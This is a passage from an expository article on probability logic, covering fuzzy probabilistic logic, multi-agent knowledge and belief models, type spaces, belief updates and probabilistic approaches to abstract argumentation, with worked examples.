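- α → β has the value 1 if α's value is no greater than β's, and otherwise 1 minus the difference.

In the running example, where P(a) = 0.7 and P(b) = 0.6, the formula Pr(a) → Pr(b) has the value 0.9. This is the degree to which a is no more probable than b, and it is just below 1 because a is slightly more probable. Kozhemiachenko and Sedlár (2025), in *Complexity of Łukasiewicz Modal Probabilistic Logics*, count such imprecise comparisons among the advantages of the many-valued approach, along with its simpler syntax and axioms. For yes-or-no answers, FP has an operator △ that leaves the value 1 unchanged and turns all other values into 0.

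Sums are capped at 1, so Pr(a) ⊕ Pr(a) has the value 1 in this example, not 1.4. A formula meant to express "twice as probable as a" must therefore also require that a has probability at most 1/2.

An FP formula is satisfiable if some distribution gives it the value 1. Flaminio and colleagues state that satisfiability is NP-complete and that entailment from finitely many premises is coNP-complete. Linear weight formulas have the same complexity, so writing the constraints in fuzzy logic doesn't make these problems easier in the worst case. Limiting the formulas inside Pr to disjunctions or conjunctions of two literals doesn't lower the complexity either, since FP can still express the colouring problem. Kozhemiachenko and Sedlár add products and modal operators to such a logic. They prove that entailment at a world is PSPACE-complete if each world has access to only finitely many others,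 and that for a fragment of the language it is PSPACE-complete even without this condition.

FP also supports abduction, the search for an explanation. Flaminio and colleagues imagine observing that at least 20 per cent of days in a town are both cold and rainy. In the town's records, cold days are 1.5 times as common as warm ones, rainy days are more common than sunny ones, and days that are cold or rainy are twice as common as days that are both sunny and warm. An explanation must assign probabilities to "sunny", "warm" and "sunny and warm" that are consistent with the records and entail the observation.

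Suppose that 40 per cent of days are warm and 30 per cent are sunny, and that all the sunny days are warm. Then 60 per cent of days are cold. Since 60 per cent are cold or rainy, it rains only on cold days. Rainy days outnumber sunny ones, so more than 30 per cent of days are both cold and rainy, which explains the observation. Checking a proposed explanation takes one satisfiability test, to show that it is consistent with the records, and one entailment test, to show that the observation follows. Finding an explanation also requires searching through the candidates.

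## How does the logic handle several agents, knowledge and beliefs about beliefs?

Card players and bidders need opinions about what other people believe as well as about the facts. In Fagin and Halpern's language for several agents, agent i's probability terms are written pᵢ(φ), and φ may itself contain such terms. If I am agent 1 and she is agent 2, "I doubt that she thinks rain is likely" becomes

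p₁(p₂(rain) > 0.5) < 0.5.

The knowledge operator Kᵢ means "agent i knows that". For example, K₁(p₂(rain) ≥ 0.9) means that agent 1 knows that agent 2 is nearly sure of rain, while p₁(K₂ rain) ≥ 0.9 means that agent 1 is nearly sure that agent 2 knows it will rain.

### Beliefs that vary from state to state

One distribution over possible worlds cannot interpret such formulas, because an agent's beliefs now differ from one possibility to another. The models therefore consist of states, and two states may agree on every atom but differ in what someone believes. For each agent i and state s, a model supplies two things:

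- a set Kᵢ(s), containing the states that agent i cannot distinguish from s;
- a probability space, which consists of a non-empty set of states Sᵢₛ, called the sample space, and a measure on its measurable subsets.

Indistinguishability is an equivalence relation, so it divides the states into cells. Write Pᵢₛ(φ) for the measure of the set of states in Sᵢₛ where φ is true, and assume again that all such sets are measurable. The new clauses are:

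- Kᵢφ is true at s exactly when φ is true at every state in Kᵢ(s);
- c₁pᵢ(φ₁) + … + cₖpᵢ(φₖ) ≥ d is true at s exactly when c₁Pᵢₛ(φ₁) + … + cₖPᵢₛ(φₖ) ≥ d.

Every formula, including an inequality, now has a truth value at each state, so we can evaluate a nested formula from the inside out by finding the states where the inner formula is true and adding up their probabilities. The language also allows mixed formulas such as a ∧ (p₁(b) ≥ 0.5), which the earlier language excluded.

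A small game, adapted from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows how levels of belief build up. Ann (agent 1) plays up or down, and Bob (agent 2) plays left or right. Each is certain of their own move and unsure of the other's.

| Player | Own move | Belief about the other's move |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | up | left 1/2, right 1/2 |
| Ann | down | left 1/3, right 2/3 |
| Bob | left | up 1/2, down 1/2 |
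| Bob | right | up 1/4, down 3/4 |

Suppose that Ann plays up and Bob plays right. Ann then believes "left" to degree 1/2. Bob knows that she has this degree of belief only if she plays up, which he thinks has probability 1/4, so p₂(p₁(left) = 1/2) = 1/4. Ann, in turn, does not know Bob's move. If he had played left, his probability for "up" would be 1/2 rather than 1/4. She gives the two moves equal probability, so

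p₁(p₂(p₁(left) = 1/2) = 1/4) = 1/2.

### A coin chosen by an unknown bit

Sometimes an agent has no basis for assigning a probability. In another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, a computer selects a bit by a method that the agent knows nothing about. Someone then tosses a coin that is fair if the bit is 0 and lands heads with probability 2/3 if the bit is 1.

There are four states, one for each combination of bit and outcome, and the agent cannot distinguish any of them. At both states with bit 0, the sample space contains just those two states, each with probability 1/2. At both states with bit 1, it contains the other two, with 2/3 for heads and 1/3 for tails. With h for "the coin lands heads", the following formula is true at every state:

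¬Kh ∧ ¬K(p(h) = 1/2) ∧ ¬K¬(p(h) = 1/2).

The agent doesn't know that the coin lands heads. It also doesn't know whether heads has probability 1/2, but it does know that the probability is at least 1/2 and at most 2/3. Giving each value of the bit probability 1/2 would produce a single probability for heads, 7/12, but nothing the agent has learned supports that choice.

Fagin and Halpern's paper has a version with two agents, which Pacuit and Sack retell. Agent k receives a bit, tosses a fair coin and looks at it. If the bit is 1, k performs one action on heads and another on tails. If the bit is 0, k swaps the two actions. Agent i knows this procedure but sees neither the bit nor the coin. The first action has probability 1/2 whichever bit k receives, so with one sample space for each bit, i knows that probability without having any probability for the bit.

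This conclusion would not follow if all four states were in one sample space. If only the coin's outcomes have probabilities, the set containing "1 and heads" and "0 and tails" is not measurable, so the first action has no probability.

### Linking knowledge to probability

Nothing so far connects what an agent knows with what it finds probable. Fagin and Halpern consider four conditions that do. The table gives an axiom for each, stated for thresholds as in *A First-Order Logic for Reasoning about Knowledge and Probability* (Tomović, Ognjanović and Doder, 2019).

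| Condition | Requirement | Axiom |
|---|---|---|
| consistency | Sᵢₛ lies inside Kᵢ(s) | Kᵢφ → pᵢ(φ) = 1 |
| objectivity | all agents have the same probability space at s | pᵢ(φ) ≥ r → pⱼ(φ) ≥ r |
| uniformity | agent i has the same probability space at s and at every state in Sᵢₛ | pᵢ(φ) ≥ r → pᵢ(pᵢ(φ) ≥ r) = 1 |
| state-determined probability | agent i has the same probability space at s and at every state in Kᵢ(s) | pᵢ(φ) ≥ r → Kᵢ(pᵢ(φ) ≥ r) |

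The consistency condition prevents an agent from assigning positive probability to something it knows to be false. This is hard to dispute when the probabilities are the agent's present degrees of belief. It is less suitable when they are the chances before an event, since a gambler can know that a ticket lost and still believe it had a one in a thousand chance of winning.

Objectivity, the condition that all agents assign the same probabilities, suits agents who share a statistical model of a machine. It fails when one agent looks at a card the others can't see, because that agent then assigns probability 1 to the card's value while the others do not.

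Under uniformity, an agent is certain of its own degrees of belief. People may lack this certainty. For example, someone can wonder how confident they are that a friend will keep a promise. Uniformity also fails if the probabilities describe moves from one state to the next. Suppose rain follows a dry day with probability 0.1 and a wet day with probability 0.6. On a dry day, p(rain) = 0.1 is true, but the probability that it will be true the next day is only 0.9.

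State-determined probability requires agents to know their own probabilities. The example of the unknown bit violates this condition because the agent cannot tell whether heads has probability 1/2 or 2/3, but the example satisfies consistency and uniformity. These probabilities are better read as chances given the bit than as degrees of belief, since it would be strange for an ideal agent not to know its own degrees of belief.

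Consistency and state-determined probability together imply uniformity. Under state-determined probability, if pᵢ(φ) ≥ r, then agent i knows this, and under consistency, whatever agent i knows has probability 1. If objectivity holds as well, all agents know exactly the same things, so at least one of the three conditions must fail whenever agents have different information. To see why, suppose Bob cannot distinguish s from t. By state-determined probability he has the same probability space at both, and by objectivity so does Ann. By consistency, Ann cannot distinguish the states in that space from s or from t. Since indistinguishability is an equivalence relation, she cannot distinguish s from t either. The same argument works with the names exchanged, so Ann and Bob know exactly the same things.

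An axiom can be true in a model that violates the corresponding condition. Suppose a model has two states at which every formula has the same truth value. The agent can distinguish the states, but the sample space at each contains only the other. This violates consistency, yet the consistency axiom is true because the states agree on every formula. Halpern explains that the standard remedy is to look at frames, which are models without an assignment of truth values to atoms. An axiom characterises a condition if the frames on which it holds under every assignment are exactly those that meet the condition. In the example, the axiom becomes false under an assignment that makes the atom a true at only one of the two states.

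### Deferring to another probability

Higher-order probabilities raise a question that first-order ones do not: how should belief in φ relate to belief about the probability of φ? David Miller's principle, in the form the Stanford Encyclopedia gives, is

P₁(φ | P₂(φ) = b) = b.

For example, P₁ might belong to a householder and P₂ to a weather forecaster. If the householder assigns probability 1/4 to the forecaster's probability for rain being 0.8, and 3/4 to its being 0.4, the principle requires the householder to believe in rain to degree 1/4 × 0.8 + 3/4 × 0.4 = 0.5. Deferring like this is sensible when the other agent is a better-informed expert, but Bob has no reason to defer to Ann's guesses about his own move. Halpern discusses a version by Haim Gaifman in which the agent's own distribution is the same at every state and only the other distribution varies.

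When both probabilities belong to the same agent, the principle becomes an inequality:

pᵢ(φ) ≥ r·pᵢ(pᵢ(φ) ≥ r).

An agent who believes φ to degree 0.2, but is 90 per cent sure of believing it to degree at least 0.8, violates this principle, because 0.2 is less than 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Uniformity rules this out, since an agent then gives probability 1 or 0 to any claim about its own probabilities. Linglib's *Knowledge-Probability Structures*, part of a library of formalised linguistic semantics, includes this derivation and credits Halpern with proving that the principle characterises uniform structures.

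### A coin that has landed unseen

The modeller still has to decide how finely to divide the states into sample spaces. Halpern and Mark Tuttle studied this problem in 1989, and Halpern summarises it in *Knowledge and Probability in Distributed Systems* with a simple case. Agent 1 tosses a fair coin and presumably sees how it lands. Agents 2 and 3 watch the toss but don't see the outcome. What probability should agent 2 now give to heads?

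One answer is that the probability of heads is still 1/2 for agent 2, who has learned nothing since the toss that would justify changing it. Another is that the probability is now either 0 or 1, because the coin has landed, and agent 2 doesn't know which. Both answers are consistent with the logic. If agent 2's sample space contains both states, K₂(p₂(h) = 1/2) is true. If each state has its own sample space, agent 2 knows that p₂(h) = 0 ∨ p₂(h) = 1 but doesn't know which disjunct is true.

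In Halpern and Tuttle's solution, the probability is not well defined until one specifies an adversary. Agent 2 should use 1/2 against agent 3, who is equally ignorant, but against agent 1 can know only that the probability is either 0 or 1.

The value of a bet can depend on who offers it. Suppose agent 2 can pay 1 unit to receive 2.20 if the coin landed heads. If agent 3 offers the bet, agent 2 gains 0.10 on average. But agent 1 can choose to offer it only after seeing tails, in which case agent 2 always loses.

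One could defend the single value 1/2 by having agent 2 update on agent 1's offer. That works if agent 2 has probabilities for how agent 1 behaves after each outcome, but often there is no basis for them, the same problem as with the unknown bit. Dividing the sample space avoids having to invent these probabilities, but it makes the probability of heads depend on whom one is betting against, which is strange for a degree of belief.

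Splitting the sample space is easier to accept for randomised algorithms. Michael Rabin's test for prime numbers uses coin tosses and is meant to be right with high probability on every input. Halpern notes that nobody wants to assume a probability that the input will be 127,531, so the analysis uses a separate sample space for each input and takes probabilities only over the coin tosses.

### Knowledge and certainty

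Kᵢ can't be dropped by defining knowledge as probability 1. Consistency guarantees that whatever an agent knows has probability 1, but an agent can also assign probability 1 to something false, because the actual state may have probability 0. Whatever an agent knows must be true, since the actual state is always among those the agent considers possible.

In his comparison of knowledge, belief and certainty, Halpern identifies belief with certainty, meaning probability 1. If the agent has the same distribution at every state, certainty obeys KD45, a logic often recommended for belief. The agent is never certain of a contradiction, is certain of whatever follows from its certainties, and is certain about what it is and isn't certain of. It can be certain of something false, but only at a set of states with probability 0. If every state has positive probability, the agent cannot be certain of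 anything false, and certainty obeys S5, the usual logic of knowledge.

Requiring every state to have positive probability is harmless in small models but impossible in some large ones. If a dart lands at random on a line, the agent gives each point probability 0 of being hit, yet the dart hits one of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a related proposal, on which the agent considers a state possible exactly when it has positive probability. In the dart example, no state would then be possible, so the agent would count as believing every formula, including contradictions. Keeping Kᵢ as a separate operator avoids the problem because the agent can assign probability 1 to the dart missing a point without knowing that it will miss.

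### Axioms and complexity

The proof system has a copy of the probability axioms for each agent, uses Ineq for the arithmetic, and adds the laws of knowledge. Under these laws, if agent i knows φ, then φ is true. Agents know the consequences of what they know, and they know what they do and don't know. They also know every theorem. The equivalence axiom must now also cover formulas such as K₁a and K₁K₁a, which are equivalent by the laws of knowledge but not by propositional logic alone. Adding the axiom for any of the four conditions imposes that condition.

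As Tomović and colleagues report, Fagin and Halpern proved weak completeness by means of a small-model theorem, which also makes satisfiability decidable.

How hard it is to decide whether a formula is satisfiable depends on the conditions linking knowledge and probability. With two or more agents, the logic of knowledge without probabilities is already PSPACE-complete, and adding probabilities with no linking conditions keeps the problem in that class. Requiring consistency without uniformity or state-determined probability makes it complete for exponential time, even with one agent, because the agent's sample spaces can then form long chains inside a single cell. A short formula that begins with Kᵢ can impose a rule on the whole cell, such as "with positive probability, the next state has a binary counter one higher than this one", and so require an exponentially long chain. Uniformity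 prevents this because every state in a sample space must have that same sample space.

Common knowledge is another reason that infinite sets of premises cause trouble. Something is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. A set containing all these statements and the denial of common knowledge is unsatisfiable, although every finite subset is satisfiable. Tomović and colleagues obtain strong completeness by allowing infinite proofs, in a logic that also has quantifiers and permits infinitely many agents.

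Probabilistic common knowledge can be defined in two ways. Dov Monderer and Dov Samet repeat "everyone knows that the probability is at least r". Fagin and Halpern apply this operator at each level to the conjunction of φ and the previous level. The two definitions can give different results. Suppose φ is false at state s, and s is the only state where both of two agents give φ probability at least 1/2. At s, each agent divides belief equally between s and another state where φ is true. Both then give φ probability 1/2. They also give probability 1/2 to the claim that both give φ at least 1/2, and the same holds at all higher levels, so Monderer and Samet's definition is satisfied. But φ and "both give φ at least 1/2" are never true together, so Fagin and Halpern's definition fails at the second level. Tomović and colleagues call Monderer and Samet's definition more intuitive, but adopt the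 other, which Fagin and Halpern considered better suited to problems of coordinated action.

### Type spaces

Two decades earlier, in 1967–68, the game theorist John Harsanyi had introduced similar models, called type spaces, for games in which players lack information about the game or each other. Heifetz and Mongin explain that a structure in which each agent has a map from states to probability distributions is what game theorists call a type space. A player's type fixes the player's beliefs about everything, including the other players' types. In Harsanyi's version, players are certain of their own types, which amounts to uniformity, and the model can omit a separate relation for knowledge.

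Ann and Bob's game is a type space with two types for each player, and it shows that the players' beliefs need not come from a shared prior distribution. To match Ann's beliefs, a shared prior would have to make "up, left" and "up, right" equally probable, and "down, right" twice as probable as "down, left". To match Bob's, it would have to make "up, left" and "down, left" equally probable, and "down, right" three times as probable as "up, right". Then "up, left", "up, right" and "down, left" would all be equally probable, and "down, right" would have to be both twice and three times as probable as each of them.

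Heifetz and Mongin's *Probability Logic for Type Spaces* (2001) proves their threshold system sound and complete for type spaces. Meier's *An Infinitary Probability Logic for Type Spaces* achieves strong completeness by allowing infinitely long formulas and infinitary rules. Zhou adds knowledge operators and axiomatises Robert Aumann's knowledge-belief systems, which bring the game theorists' models closer to Fagin and Halpern's.

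For a single agent who is certain of its own beliefs, nesting adds nothing to what the language can express. For example, p(a ∧ (p(b) ≥ 0.6)) ≥ 0.5 is equivalent to

(p(b) ≥ 0.6) ∧ (p(a) ≥ 0.5),

because the agent gives the inner inequality probability 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. Zhou (2014), in *Probability Logic for Harsanyi Type Spaces*, proves a denesting property of this kind, and also shows that the case of several agents is more complex than that of one. Ann's beliefs about Bob's beliefs about her own do not collapse in this way, because neither player is certain of the other's type.

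### Learning something new

All these models describe beliefs at one moment. To model learning, one replaces each distribution by its conditional version. If the agent learns ψ, the new probability of φ is P(φ | ψ), provided that P(ψ) is positive. The dynamic version of the language has an operator [!ψ], where [!ψ]φ means that if ψ is true, then φ is true after everyone learns ψ. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a law that reduces statements about updated probabilities to statements about conditional ones:

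[!ψ](p(φ) ≥ q) ↔ (ψ → p([!ψ]φ | ψ) ≥ q).

The operator [!b] on the right of the law matters when φ is about probabilities. In the rain-and-bus example, the agent's degree of belief in rain (a) is 0.7, and 2/3 given a late bus (b). Suppose the agent is certain of its own beliefs, and let φ be p(a) ≥ 0.7. Before the agent learns anything, φ has probability 1 even conditional on b, since φ describes the agent's present beliefs. After the agent learns b, its belief in rain drops to 2/3, so φ is false and the agent is certain of that. The law gives the correct result because [!b]φ refers to the belief in rain after the update.

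When φ is purely propositional, the operator on the right makes no difference, and the updated probability is P(φ | ψ). Similar laws move [!ψ] past "not" and "and" until it reaches the atoms, where it disappears. A similar law holds for knowledge if learning ψ also makes the agent rule out the states where ψ is false. These laws therefore translate every formula with updates into one without them, and together with the existing axioms they are complete.

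Declining to give the unknown bit a probability also has a drawback when an agent conditions on new evidence. Suppose the selected coin lands heads ten times in a row. An agent who began with probability 1/2 for each bit would now be about 95 per cent sure that the coin is the biased one, because each head multiplies the odds of bias by 4/3. An agent with separate sample spaces for the two bits has no probability of bias to update. Either coin can produce any run of heads, so no such run will let this agent rule out either bit.

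### Actions and fuzzy truth values

*Reasoning About Probabilities, Actions, and Knowledge in Fuzzy Modal Logic* (Kozhemiachenko and Sedlár, 2026) adds knowledge and action operators to a fuzzy probability logic. The formula [a]φ means that φ holds after every possible outcome of action a. Both kinds of operator can occur outside Pr or inside it, where they describe events. In an auction, for example, Pr_A(K_B rare) is bidder A's probability that bidder B knows the item is rare. If a is an aggressive bid, Pr_A([a] B folds) is A's probability that the bid will make B fold.

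When the knowledge operator K is applied outside Pr, it takes the lowest value across the states that the agent cannot distinguish. In the example of the unknown bit, K Pr(h) is 1/2, and the dual operator, which takes the highest value, gives 2/3. The logic can thus express the lower and upper probabilities that require separate inequalities in the 1994 language.

Imprecise comparisons can now be about what another agent knows. Suppose A should bid high only if B is at least 70 per cent likely to know that the item is rare. If the probability that B knows this is 0.6, the condition has a truth value of 0.9.

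The language allows products of probabilities, and satisfiability is PSPACE-complete over models where each state has access to finitely many others. Kozhemiachenko and Sedlár identify several fragments for which satisfiability can be decided in polynomial time. But a formula inside Pr may not contain Pr, so the language can express A's opinion of what B knows but not A's opinion of how probable B thinks something is.

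## What is a degree of belief in an argument?

In the examples so far, the atoms were statements such as "it will rain tomorrow". In the epistemic approach to argumentation, the atoms are arguments, and the logic describes how strongly an agent believes each one. Arguments can attack one another, which raises the question of how far these attacks should constrain the agent's beliefs.

### Argument graphs and extensions

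In 1995 Phan Minh Dung proposed studying conflicts between arguments without looking at what the arguments say. An argument graph has a node for each argument and an arrow for each attack. Hunter (2022), in *Introduction to Probabilistic Approaches to Computational Argumentation*, gives a simple case:

- A: let's take the metro home;
- B: there is a metro strike on;
- C: most trains are still running.

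C attacks B, and B attacks A.

A semantics for such graphs specifies which sets of arguments are jointly acceptable. These sets are called extensions. Dung's semantics use two notions. A set is conflict-free if it contains no argument together with one of its attackers. A set defends an argument if it attacks every attacker of that argument. In *Probabilities on Extensions in Abstract Argumentation*, Thimm, Baroni and colleagues define the main kinds of extension as follows.

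| Extension | Definition | In the metro chain |
|---|---|---|
| admissible | a conflict-free set that defends all its members | ∅, {C}, {A, C} |
| complete | an admissible set that contains every argument it defends | {A, C} |
| grounded | the smallest complete set | {A, C} |
| preferred | a complete set that is not part of a larger one | {A, C} |
| stable | a complete set that attacks every argument outside it | {A, C} |

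The set {A} is conflict-free but not admissible, because nothing in it attacks B. The set {C} is admissible but not complete, because it defends A by attacking B but does not include A.

All the semantics from "complete" downwards give the same result on this chain, but they can differ when two arguments attack each other. Suppose a doctor has one argument for treating high blood pressure with diuretics and another for using beta blockers, and each attacks the other. The empty set and the two single-argument sets are complete. The empty set is also grounded, and the two single-argument sets are also preferred and stable.

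One can also describe a complete extension by labelling its members "in", the arguments they attack "out", and the rest "undecided". In the doctor's case, the grounded labelling leaves both arguments undecided.

Dung's semantics give every argument the same weight. Someone who hears the metro exchange may doubt C, perhaps because the speaker is often wrong about trains. But nothing in the graph attacks C, so the listener must accept it under every semantics in the table except admissibility.

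### Sets of arguments as possible worlds

Thimm's 2012 paper *A Probabilistic Semantics for Abstract Argumentation* represents doubts about arguments by assigning probabilities to sets of arguments. Each argument becomes an atom, which is true when the agent accepts the argument, so a possible world is a set of accepted arguments. The degree of belief in an argument is the total probability of the sets that contain it.

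The distribution from the rain-and-bus example, applied to two arguments A and B, assigns 0.4 to {A, B}, 0.3 to {A}, 0.2 to {B} and 0.1 to the empty set. Belief in A is still 0.7 and belief in B is still 0.6. The term p(A ∧ ¬B) denotes the probability of accepting A without B, here 0.3. The language, its axioms and the complexity results stay the same because none of them depends on what the atoms mean.

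In *Probabilistic Argumentation with Epistemic Extensions and Incomplete Information*, Hunter and Thimm (2018) say that an agent believes an argument if its probability is above 0.5, disbelieves it if the probability is below 0.5, and does neither if the probability is exactly 0.5. The epistemic extension is the set of arguments that the agent believes.

Belief here is again threshold belief, so an agent can believe every argument in its epistemic extension and still be certain that they are not all acceptable together.

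### Two kinds of uncertainty

The constellations approach instead uses probabilities to describe uncertainty about which argument graph is the right one. It defines a probability distribution over graphs that contain some of the arguments and attacks. The probability of an argument is the sum of the probabilities of the graphs in which it is acceptable under an ordinary semantics.

An example from Hunter shows how much the two approaches can differ. One friend argues that a picnic in a hay field would be unpleasant for John because he has hay fever. Another attacks this argument by replying that John has taken a homeopathic medicine and therefore won't suffer. A listener who thinks that homeopathic medicine is just water might believe the first argument to degree 0.9 and the second to degree 0.

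Suppose the listener is certain that the friends have put forward these two arguments and that the reply attacks the original. In the constellations approach, a single graph then has probability 1, and its grounded extension contains only the reply. So the reply gets probability 1 and the original argument gets 0. These numbers describe only what follows from a graph the listener is sure about, so they don't contradict the listener's beliefs.

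The constellations approach gives more interesting numbers when the graph is uncertain. Polberg, Hunter and Thimm (2017), in *Belief in Attacks in Epistemic Probabilistic Argumentation*, consider these possibilities for an argument A that may attack B:

| Graph | Probability | Grounded extension |
|---|---|---|
| A attacks B | 0.09 | {A} |
| A and B, without the attack | 0.81 | {A, B} |
| A alone | 0.01 | {A} |
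| B alone | 0.09 | {B} |

A has probability 0.91 and B has 0.90. Both can be this high because the attack between them is probably absent. If the attack were known to exist, these numbers would be hard to defend as degrees of belief in the two arguments.

### Postulates for belief

How should beliefs respond to attacks? Hunter and Thimm state a series of conditions, or postulates, that a distribution may satisfy. The main ones are these:

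| A distribution is | if it satisfies | for every |
|---|---|---|
| rational | p(A) > 0.5 → p(B) ≤ 0.5 | attack of A on B |
| coherent | p(A) + p(B) ≤ 1 | attack of A on B |
| semi-founded | p(A) ≥ 0.5 | unattacked argument A |
| founded | p(A) = 1 | unattacked argument A |
| semi-optimistic | p(A) + p(B₁) + … + p(Bₖ) ≥ 1 | attacked argument A, with attackers B₁, …, Bₖ |

Semi-optimism requires high belief in an argument when belief in its attackers is low. If A has one attacker and the agent believes that attacker to degree 0.1, belief in A must be at least 0.9. A distribution is optimistic if it is semi-optimistic and founded, and justifiable if it is also coherent.

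All these conditions are linear weight formulas. A finite graph has finitely many attacks, so a single conjunction can impose a postulate on the whole graph.

Coherence implies rationality, because if P(A) is above 0.5, coherence requires P(B) to be below 0.5. The values 0.7 and 0.6 violate both conditions if they are beliefs in an attacker and its target. They add up to 1.3, so by Fréchet's lower bound the agent assigns a probability of at least 0.3 to accepting both arguments despite the attack.

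Thimm and colleagues prove that a distribution is coherent if it gives positive probability only to conflict-free sets. If A attacks B, no conflict-free set contains both, so each set's probability counts toward at most one of P(A) and P(B), and their sum is at most 1.

The converse fails, even for beliefs in single arguments. Suppose three arguments attack one another in a circle, and an agent believes each to degree 0.5. The degrees for any two of them add up to 1, so the beliefs are coherent. But no conflict-free set contains more than one of these arguments, so under a distribution over conflict-free sets the three degrees would add up to at most 1, not 1.5. The stronger condition p(A ∧ B) = 0 for every attack would exclude this case and can be expressed in the language, but the postulates constrain only the probabilities of single arguments.

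Rationality also has a defect, since averaging rational beliefs can produce beliefs that are not rational. Hunter and Thimm give an example with two people. One believes an attacker to degree 1 and its target to degree 0.4, and the other believes them to degrees 0.4 and 0.8. Both people are rational, since neither believes both arguments, but their average beliefs of 0.7 and 0.6 are not rational. This can happen because the formula for rationality amounts to the disjunction p(A) ≤ 0.5 ∨ p(B) ≤ 0.5, and the region that satisfies a disjunction need not be convex. Averaging preserves coherence, which is a single inequality.

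Hunter tests five distributions for rationality on a chain of three arguments. The next table adds three more distributions and applies the other postulates to the metro example, where C attacks B and B attacks A.

| P(A) | P(B) | P(C) | Rational | Coherent | Semi-founded | Semi-optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
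| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | yes | yes | no | no |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | no | no | yes | no |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.5 | no | no | yes | yes |
| 1 | 0.4 | 1 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The last row is the only justifiable distribution for this graph. Foundation requires P(C) = 1, coherence then requires P(B) = 0, and semi-optimism requires P(A) = 1.

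The third row represents the listener who distrusts C and thinks the strike will stop the metro. This opinion seems sensible, although it is neither semi-founded nor semi-optimistic. Hunter and Thimm describe such a listener, who watches a television debate at home, can't add counterarguments to the graph, and may disbelieve an argument that nobody in the debate has attacked. Foundation is reasonable only when the graph contains every objection the agent knows of. Rationality doesn't need this assumption, and Hunter and Thimm recommend it as a flexible alternative to Dung's definitions.

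They also consider a stricter condition, that p(A) + p(B) = 1 whenever A attacks B, but conclude that it constrains beliefs too much. Under this condition, an agent must believe all the attackers of an argument to the same degree, and if three arguments attack one another in a cycle, the agent must believe each to degree 0.5.

### From postulates to extensions

Rationality is exactly what makes the epistemic extension conflict-free, because it prevents an agent from believing both an attacker and its target. To obtain Dung's other extensions, one needs more postulates. Sylwia Polberg and Anthony Hunter supply them in *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation* (2017):

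- Protective: if the agent believes an argument, it disbelieves all the attackers.
- Strict: if the agent believes an argument, it disbelieves everything the argument attacks.
- Discharging: if the agent disbelieves an argument, it believes at least one of the attackers.
- Trusting: if the agent disbelieves all the attackers of an argument, it believes the argument.

An argument is labelled "in" if the agent believes it, "out" if the agent disbelieves it, and "undecided" if its probability is 0.5. This labelling is admissible exactly when the distribution is protective and discharging, and complete exactly when it satisfies all four postulates.

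The proof translates the definitions. In an admissible labelling, if an argument is in, all its attackers are out (the protective postulate), and if an argument is out, at least one of its attackers is in (the discharging postulate). In a complete labelling, each undecided argument must also have no attacker that is in and at least one attacker that is not out. The strict postulate guarantees the first of these conditions, and the trusting postulate guarantees the second.

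The remaining extensions need no new postulates. Among the complete labellings, the stable ones have no undecided arguments, the preferred ones have as many arguments in as possible, and the grounded one has as few in as possible. (Here "as many" and "as few" refer to inclusion between sets.)

Hunter and Thimm propose a shorter characterisation, in which a distribution corresponds to a complete labelling exactly when it is coherent and founded and uses only the values 0, 0.5 and 1. These conditions are not quite sufficient. If two arguments attack each other and an agent believes both to degree 0, the distribution meets all three conditions but labels both arguments out, although neither has an attacker that is in. The discharging postulate excludes this case.

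Whether it should be ruled out depends on where the agent's reasons come from. Hunter imagines three arguments about a party: Ann will go, so Bob won't; Bob will go, so Carl won't; Carl will go, so Ann won't. The attacks form a circle, so the only admissible set is the empty one. But someone who knows the three people might believe the arguments to degrees 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. These beliefs are rational and even coherent, and the epistemic extension contains just the first argument. They are not discharging, because the agent disbelieves the third argument for a reason outside the graph, without believing its attacker.

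Thimm found a different connection, based on entropy. The justifiable distribution with the greatest entropy gives each argument a degree of belief that matches its label in the grounded labelling, with 1 for in, 0 for out and 0.5 for undecided. If the graph has stable labellings, they correspond to the justifiable distributions with the least entropy.

The explanation for the result about the grounded labelling starts with the unattacked arguments, which a justifiable distribution must give probability 1. The distribution must therefore give 0 to everything they attack, then 1 to any argument whose attackers all have 0, and so on. This process fixes the probabilities of exactly the arguments that the grounded labelling marks as in or out. Each remaining argument has at least one attacker that also remains, so believing all of them to degree 0.5 satisfies both coherence and semi-optimism.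 Treating them as independent with probability 0.5 each spreads belief as evenly as possible.

A distribution has the minimum entropy, 0, when it gives probability 1 to a single set of arguments. If the distribution is justifiable, coherence ensures that the set is conflict-free, and optimism ensures that every argument outside it has an attacker inside it, so the set is stable.

Justifiable distributions also include some that correspond to no complete labelling. In one of Thimm's examples, an agent believes each of two conflicting arguments to degree 0.5 and a third argument, which both of them attack, to degree 0. Semi-optimism allows this because it adds up the attackers' probabilities, so two half-believed attackers reduce the lower limit on belief in the third argument as much as one fully believed attacker would. Thimm sees this as a weak form of accrual, the idea that more reasons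 against a claim should lower belief in it. The effect can be too strong, since ten attackers believed to degree 0.1 each remove the lower limit completely, even if all ten repeat the same objection.

### Filling in missing beliefs

People may be willing to give degrees of belief for only some arguments. Hunter and Thimm complete such a partial assignment by choosing the distribution with the greatest entropy among those that agree with it and satisfy the chosen postulates. Coherence, foundation and optimism each define a closed, convex set of distributions, so if any distribution fits, exactly one has maximum entropy. Rationality does not guarantee a unique one because its set is not convex.

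Suppose a traveller in the metro example assigns a degree of belief only to C, and sets it at 0.8. If we require coherence alone, belief in B can be at most 0.2. Maximum entropy then gives B 0.2, the permitted value closest to 0.5, and gives A 0.5. If we also require semi-optimism, belief in B must be exactly 0.2 and belief in A exactly 0.8. So the choice of postulates determines whether the traveller is undecided about taking the metro or fairly confident.

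A partial assignment can also contradict the graph. If someone reports 0.7 for an attacker and 0.6 for its target, no coherent distribution assigns both values. Hunter and Thimm's *Probabilistic Reasoning with Abstract Argumentation Frameworks* provides ways to measure the size of such a conflict and to reason despite it. One simple repair would be to lower both numbers by 0.15, to 0.55 and 0.45.

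Potyka's *Abstract Argumentation with Markov Networks* instead obtains probability distributions by encoding the argument graph as a Markov network, a model that multiplies numerical weights for neighbouring nodes. The resulting beliefs satisfy several of Hunter and Thimm's postulates.

### Can an argument have a probability?

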